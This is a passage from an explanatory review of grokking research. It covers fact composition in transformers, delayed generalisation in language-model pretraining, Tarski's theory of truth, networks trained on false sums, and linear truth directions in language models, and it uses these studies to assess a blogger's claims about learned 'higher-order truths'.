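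When Wang and colleagues asked the transformer directly for the missing ages, it gave most of them correctly, although no training example had stated them. Each person with a missing age appeared in about 54 comparisons, which often leave few possible values. Internally, the network had combined many separate relations into a fact that it could then use elsewhere. This result is more relevant to the relation claim than the contest is, and Jen D. could fairly have emphasized it more.

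### Giving the second step access to the facts

If composition fails because the upper layers lack their own copy of a fact, sharing weights between the two halves of the network should help. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share the weights of the first four, the network learned to combine isolated facts, though much later than it learned to combine practised ones.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied this more thoroughly by running the same four layers repeatedly. With one run, the network never learned to combine isolated facts. With two runs, it learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training set, and with four, after about 2,000. The network first memorised, then generalised to practised facts, and finally to isolated ones.

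Kohli and colleagues also trained networks on longer chains of facts. Repeating the layers more often at test time let these networks answer questions with more steps than any in their training data. This is some of the best evidence that a network can learn a rule it can apply repeatedly, and not just a fixed two-step procedure. However, too many repetitions made the answers worse.

A standard transformer can also learn to combine isolated facts if the training data present them differently. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used a smaller world with 200 entities. They showed the network every atomic fact a second time, using a placeholder symbol to move the fact to the position it would have as the second step of a question. The training set still contained no inferred facts based on isolated ones. Accuracy on these inferred facts had stayed near zero without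 the extra examples, but with them it rose late in training and eventually became perfect.

They then removed parts of the new training data to see what was necessary:

- When only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the network didn't learn to combine them.
- When only some of the isolated facts did, it learned to combine only some.
- When there were no inferred facts in training at all, it failed on practised and isolated facts alike.

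The network needed examples of composition, and the practised and isolated facts had to share a format. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format lets the network process both kinds of fact in the same way. On this evidence, the failure isn't a fixed limit of the transformer design. But the network still had to train on each isolated fact in the right position, which a person who understood the rule wouldn't need to do.

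### Facts learned after grokking

Training for all these networks included the isolated facts from the start. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a grokked network learns new facts. They took networks with shared weights that could already combine isolated facts and trained them further on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones to prevent forgetting.

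Suppose the new fact is that Michelle's favourite colour is green. A person who knows that Michelle is Barack's wife can immediately name his wife's favourite colour. The networks still identified Michelle as the bridge entity, but failed when the second step needed a new fact. They often succeeded immediately when the first step used a new fact and the second an old one.

It's a little surprising that sharing weights didn't solve this. The network probably represents Michelle with one vector when it works out internally who she is and a different one when the question names her. It would then learn the new fact in connection with her name, but start the second step from the other vector. He et al. describe this kind of mismatch as the usual explanation for failures in standard transformers, but they don't establish that it caused this one.

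He and colleagues also compared a network that grokked slowly with one given extra training questions that used each isolated fact in both the first and the second step. The slow network took about a million steps to reach stable accuracy on isolated facts, and the other took about 300,000. Both ended up using the same two-step method, and both had the same difficulty with new facts. The researchers conclude that the method forms early for the practised facts, and that grokking gradually extends it to the remaining facts.

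In another run, the extra questions used the isolated facts only in the second step. Test accuracy again rose late, but this time the logit lens didn't find the correct bridge entity in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". The logit lens can miss information stored in an unfamiliar form, so this result alone doesn't prove that the network skipped the intermediate step. But when the network learned new facts, it memorised them but couldn't combine them with old ones, which suggests that it had found a narrower solution.

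These results give the relation claim mixed support. The networks represent relations, and causal tracing shows that they use these representations. In the composition task, however, the relations are random, so the 2,000 entities have no overall pattern for an abstraction to summarise. The network instead learns a method for following one relation after another. The method works for new combinations, but only with facts that training has stored where the method can use them. More varied training data produce the same method sooner, so a long delay isn't necessary.

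### Questions from Wikipedia

Real collections of facts contain far fewer inferences than these invented worlds. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The dataset has only about one inferred fact for every two atomic ones, and a transformer trained on its original comparison questions did not improve late in training.

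They therefore used a language model to generate more data. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they increased the atomic facts from 120 to 1,000 and the inferred facts from 60 to 8,000. For composition, they increased the atomic facts from 200 to 800 and the inferred facts from 100 to 5,000. They report that even adding false facts could help, because what mattered was how the facts were connected.

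| Task | New combinations of practised facts | Isolated facts | Isolated facts, without grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Composition | 93% | 7% | 3% |

The results closely match those from the invented worlds. The network generalised to isolated facts on comparison questions but not on composition questions, so the abstract's claim of 95–100% accuracy is true only of comparison. The reported results are also the best of three runs, and the facts were short triplets such as "Paris, country, France". When Abramov and colleagues used full paragraphs instead, the network had trouble generalising to isolated facts even on comparison questions.

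The data are only partly real because a language model generated most of the training facts. The experiment shows that grokking can occur with recognisable facts if researchers first make them as densely connected as those in an artificial dataset.

### Grokking while a language model learns from text

Language models usually train on their text only about once, so there is no clear point at which they have fitted the training data and no ready-made test set. Researchers looking for grokking in these models have to define both.

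In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorised from the step at which its loss fell and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each version to follow instructions, then tested it on standard questions about mathematics, code, common sense and college-level chemistry.

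They found no moment when the whole model grokked. But they report "local" grokking, in which accuracy on a group of questions rose well after the loss on a related group of texts had settled. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

Li and colleagues grouped the questions by the step at which the model's answers became consistently correct. Any group chosen this way will show accuracy rise at about that step, whatever the cause, so the jump is weak evidence. They also acknowledge that a model can have a low loss on a text before it has trained on it. It would be wrong to call such a text "memorised", because predicting an unseen text well is already a form of generalisation.

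Each layer of OLMoE contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any given input. Li and colleagues also found that related inputs increasingly used the same experts after the loss had settled. The similarity in expert use was strongly correlated with test accuracy, which fits the idea that the model was replacing separate memories with shared methods. But the correlations come from at most ten saved versions of the model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated.

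Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise that study because it tested the model only after extra training and had no proper test set. They instead studied grammar in much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million weights. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

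They divided the pairs by whether the important phrase, such as "these dogs bark" or its ungrammatical counterpart, appeared word for word in the training text. They measured the delay as the number of training steps between reaching 80% accuracy on the pairs whose phrases had appeared and reaching 80% on the others. They found a delay for five grammatical rules. For each rule, they also split the pairs at random 1,000 times, and the delay was usually too long for chance to explain.

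This is a more careful test, but the effect is weaker than ordinary grokking. The researchers measured the delay from when performance on the familiar phrases reached 80%, and performance was still improving at that point. They also kept only rules that the models learned at a convenient speed within 2,000 steps. Phrases in the training text probably also use words that are more common, and random splits don't control for that. The delay may therefore partly show that models learn common words first.

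The most interesting result for the relation claim concerns the models' internal vectors. Muckatira and colleagues averaged the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences over the familiar phrases. The resulting direction became better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences among the unfamiliar ones, as we'd expect if the models were forming a general representation of each rule. The differences also spread over more independent directions after generalisation, whereas Jen D. takes a fall in rank as the sign of abstraction. (Jen D.'s evidence concerns the rank of the weights, so the two findings are compatible.)

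### Whether grokking matters outside the laboratory

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is largely confined to small algorithmic datasets. In their view, attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed, and researchers have produced it with other kinds of data only by greatly enlarging the starting weights. They think grokking is useful for testing broader theories of how networks learn, but not worth explaining as a puzzle of its own. They note that it has already led to better ways of measuring progress during training.

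The newer studies don't refute them. Abramov and colleagues had to change the data before grokking appeared, Li and colleagues found none in the model as a whole, and the delays in grammar are modest. The experiments with invented facts suggest why grokking might be rare. It happens only when the training data contain an intermediate number of inferences. With too few, the network never learns the rule, and with very many, it learns the rule without a delay.

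A large body of text presumably contains some subjects in that middle range, so a language model could grok particular rules while its overall training curve looked normal. That would make grokking hard to find in practice, but this is still a conjecture. Nobody has yet decoded such a rule in a large language model and followed it through a clear delay and jump, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

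## Are the learned relations truths, and does the network check its answers against them?

A network that has grokked modular addition has a general rule for adding. Jen D. goes further and says it has learned "higher order truths" and tests its answers against them. Jen D. borrows terms from the logician Alfred Tarski to describe this, but mostly misuses them. The idea may still be sound, so it helps to judge it separately from the terms.

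### Tarski's definition of truth

In 1933, Tarski published a method for defining "true sentence" in formal languages. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions* explains, the method uses two languages. The object language contains the sentences that are true or false. The metalanguage contains the definition of truth, so it must be able to name the object language's sentences and also express whatever they express. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* uses German as an example of an object language and English as its metalanguage. In English, we can then write:

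"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

This is an instance of the T-schema. If the metalanguage includes the object language, the instance becomes: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This doesn't state what colour snow is. The T-schema is a test for definitions of truth. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, describes a criterion for the "material adequacy" of such a definition. Corcoran and Weber, in *Tarski's Convention T*, explain that a definition meets this criterion only if we can prove every instance of the schema from the definition.

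Tarski also proved that arithmetic can't serve as its own metalanguage. To see why, give every sentence of arithmetic a code number, so that formulas about numbers can also describe sentences. Now suppose that some arithmetical formula True(*n*) holds for the code numbers of all the true sentences and no others. A general result called the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence *L*, with code number ℓ, such that

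*L* if and only if not True(ℓ)

If *L* is true, True(ℓ) doesn't hold, so the formula leaves out a true sentence. If *L* is false, True(ℓ) holds, so the formula includes a false one. Since the formula fails either way, no such formula exists, which is the undefinability theorem.

### What arithmetic can prove

Jen D. takes the theorem to mean that "there is no way to prove that 1+1=2 using basic arithmetic alone". That is wrong. The usual axioms start from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two of the axioms describe addition:

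*a* + 0 = *a*

*a* + S(*b*) = S(*a* + *b*)

The proof takes one line:

1 + 1 = S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)) = 2

The axioms also rule out the post's other example, 1 + 1 = 328. Two numbers with the same next number are equal, so 2 = 328 would imply 0 = 326. That is impossible because 326 comes after 325 and, by another axiom, 0 doesn't come after any number. A footnote in the post mentions that Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead needed hundreds of pages to reach such results. They needed that many because they were trying to derive arithmetic from logic.

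The undefinability theorem is about arithmetic truth as a whole, including sentences about infinitely many numbers at once. It doesn't rule out defining truth for a limited set of sentences. One of Tarski's examples was a finite language, for which he listed the true sentences. Modular addition allows the same approach. There are 97³ = 912,673 statements of the form *a* + *b* = *c* modulo 97, and 9,409 of them are true. The full addition table defines truth for these statements, so the theorem doesn't prevent a network from learning it.

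Jen D. is right that nobody can effectively check the truth of every sentence of arithmetic. A metalanguage can define arithmetic truth, but that doesn't solve the problem, because no computer program can decide for every sentence whether it is true.

### A law that exposes a wrong answer

Newton's laws are not a T-schema either. They describe how planets move, in the same language as a report of Mercury's distance from the sun. The T-schema instance for that report would be: "Mercury is 36 million miles from the sun" is true if and only if Mercury is 36 million miles from the sun. This holds wherever Mercury is, so we can't use it to detect a wrong observation.

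The most charitable reading sets aside Tarski and takes a "higher-order truth" to be a regularity that covers many cases and can be used to show that one of them is wrong. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model's features can connect different appearances of the same thing, much as concepts do. It treats grokking as a first indication that training can produce such higher-level mechanisms.

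A learned rule for addition fits this reading well. It covers every cell of the table, and a person could use it to find misprints. But a regularity can be wrong. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's laws couldn't account for. The observations were correct, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained them.

A network could also learn a false regularity. In the earlier addition table, every answer is one too large, so 1 + 1 = 3. The symbols for the answers are arbitrary, so this table is the correct one with its answers renamed. If the network has separate weights for inputs and answers, it should grok the false table as easily as the true one, and 1 + 1 = 2 would then be an error under the rule it learned.

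Besides the learned relations, a network with its own truth predicate would need an internal signal of correctness that affects what it does next, for example by making it give less weight to a source that has just made a false statement. The addition network receives *a* and *b*, but it can't receive the statement "*a* + *b* = *c*" and classify it as true or false. We could do that ourselves by counting the statement as true whenever *c* gets the network's highest score. If the network is always right, this is a correct definition of truth for these statements, but it is our definition, stated in our language.

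### Computing, scoring and checking

To check its answers, a network would have to retrieve a candidate answer, test it, and replace it if it failed. A network can instead compute an answer directly, or score every possible answer and pick the highest. The addition networks that researchers have decoded compute the position of the sum on their circles, then score every possible answer against that position.

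The network compares every candidate answer with the sum, which can loosely be called checking. But it doesn't retrieve an answer before comparing, and no later step can change the answer it picks.

A two-layer network can't check a retrieved answer, because its hidden neurons all compute at the same time and the output layer adds up their contributions. If some neurons store memorised answers and others compute the rule, both groups affect the final answer, but neither receives the other's result. A deeper network could in principle retrieve an answer in one layer and test it in a later one.

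### Training on false sums

When the training data is correct, memorization and the learned rule give the same answers, so it's hard to tell whether one corrects the other. Researchers can separate them by making some training answers false.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks on half the addition problems modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers (about 1,650 of 4,700) with random ones. The table shows the results at four strengths of weight decay. Training accuracy measures agreement with the training answers, including the false ones, so a network that corrects them scores lower.

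| Weight decay | False training sums | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | memorised | near 100% | near 100% |
| 5 | some memorised, the rest corrected | between 65% and 100% | near 100% |
| 15 | corrected | about 65% | 100% |
| 20 | corrected at first | about 65%, then falls to chance | 100%, then falls to chance |

The run without weight decay is the most informative because the network still gave the false answers it had memorised, even though it had learned the rule well enough to answer almost every new question correctly. If it had been checking its answers against the rule, it should have rejected the false ones.

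With enough weight decay, the network did override the errors, but by losing the false answers it had memorized. Doshi and colleagues report that training accuracy first rose to nearly 100% along with test accuracy, and later dropped suddenly as the network unlearned them. This unlearning resembles the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues observed with correct data.

However, when the training set covered most of the table, networks corrected some of the false answers even without weight decay. These corrections don't require the network to check its answers either, because the rule may have contributed more to the score than a weakly stored memory did.

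The memories and the rule were also in largely separate neurons. Doshi and colleagues told these neurons apart by measuring how closely each one's weights followed a single wave. Removing the least wave-like neurons made the network lose its memorised false answers but keep the rule, and removing the most wave-like ones had the opposite effect. This counts against the part of the checking claim that places the memories and the rule in the same weights.

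With batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each neuron's output, the rule came closer to overriding memorisation. The memorising neurons remained, but training reduced their outputs and increased those of the neurons that follow the rule. However, each neuron's learned scaling is the same for every question, so the network isn't checking individual answers.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested much heavier corruption. They trained two-layer networks on half the table for addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers replaced. At 80%, about 5,100 of the training sums were false and 1,300 were true. The networks answered new questions poorly. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. A network built from the discarded parts still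 gave most of the memorised false answers.

This result supports one part of the checking claim, because the rule and the memories shared the same neurons, much as in Jen D.'s comparison with steganography. It counts against the other part, because the full network gave wrong answers even though it contained a nearly perfect rule. Having the rule was not enough to make the network use it as a check.

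Designing the filter required knowing that the rule consists of waves, and the filter may have cleaned up a rule that was rougher inside the network. Liu and Lu also tried to separate the neurons without that knowledge. This improved test accuracy, but by less than the filter did.

### Truth directions in language models

Language models are a better place to look for a representation of truth, because they can take in whole statements and their training text contains many false ones. Researchers usually search with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal vectors for statements they have labelled true or false. For a statement with internal vector *h*, the probe estimates

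probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w* · (*h* − *μ*)))

where *μ* is the average vector. Training the probe finds the weights *w*, which researchers call a truth direction.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four language models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

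Some of their results suggest a fairly general representation of truth. In the largest Llama model they tested, a probe trained only on simple sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on statements about which country a city is in. The score rose to 1.0 when the prompt included a question about whether each statement was correct. In earlier work, which they review, truth directions had also carried over between topics.

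Negated statements are harder for probes to classify. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on them from layer 4. But from layers 4 to 10 it scored about 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In those layers, it was probably detecting whether the city and country belong together. It handled negation well only from the middle layers on. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe.

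The probes also transferred poorly to statements that take several steps to verify. Poulis and colleagues trained one on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on those statements scored 0.82. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The truth direction also depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked the model to judge correctness, the direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the original one.

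*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found a similar weakness in conversations. Probes worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to think about truth and lies significantly improved the results.

So language models contain signals that track truth, at least for simple statements, but there may not be one signal that works in every case. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with truth, as the negation results show.

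### A network that compares statements with its memory

The closest thing to the checking that Jen D. describes is in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025). They asked why a model that only predicts text would learn to represent truth. Their answer is that false statements tend to occur together, so recognising one helps to predict the next. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

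In one experiment, small transformers were trained on pairs of facts, such as "France, Paris; Italy, Rome". Both facts were true in most examples, and in the rest both had their correct answers replaced with random ones. The network could therefore use the first fact to predict how likely the second answer was to match the one it had learned.

A simplified version shows how this works. Training leads the network to turn a country into "its capital minus the country", and a capital into "its country minus the capital". It then adds the two results:

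France, Paris: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

France, Rome: (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome) ≠ 0

A statement cancels out if it is true and leaves a remainder if it is false. The network then rescales its vectors to a standard length. If there is no remainder, this rescaling amplifies the memorised answer to the second fact and makes the network more confident in it.

Here the network does compare a statement with stored knowledge, and the comparison changes its output. But it uses memory to test a statement in the prompt, which is the reverse of Jen D.'s post, where an abstraction tests the network's own likely answer. Ravfogel and colleagues make clear that "true" means only that the answer is the usual one for that subject in the training data.

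The truth direction also seems to affect the answers of a full-sized language model, Llama 3 8B. When Ravfogel and colleagues put false sentences before a question, the probability of the correct answer was less than a quarter of what it was after true sentences. Shifting the model's internal vectors along the truth direction tended to raise that probability.

With 99% of the training examples true, a one-layer network memorised its 512 facts within 1,000 batches of examples, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. The timing closely resembles grokking, but this isn't grokking as defined earlier, because the truth direction also lowers the training loss. The researchers also weren't measuring a gap between training and test accuracy.

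The delay may instead reflect how little the network gains from distinguishing true examples from false ones. This distinction reduces uncertainty by up to one bit per prediction when half the examples are true, but by only about 0.08 bits when 99% are true. The truth direction appeared later when false examples were rarer. When all the examples were true, it never appeared in the fully trained networks, although the simplified theory had predicted that it could.

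The training setup gives reason to doubt that ordinary grokking produces a representation of truth. The standard arithmetic datasets contain only correct answers, so distinguishing true from false doesn't help a network. The corrupted datasets do contain false answers, but these are scattered at random, so one false answer doesn't help predict the next. These networks also never receive a completed sum as input, so they have no statement to classify as true or false.

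No published study appears to link truth directions to grokking. In the closest result, Muckatira and colleagues found a late-forming direction in language models that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but a grammatical sentence can be false. Researchers could test for a link directly by adding clusters of false statements to a task that networks are known to grok, such as Wang and colleagues' invented facts, and checking whether a truth direction forms during the delay before the network generalizes.
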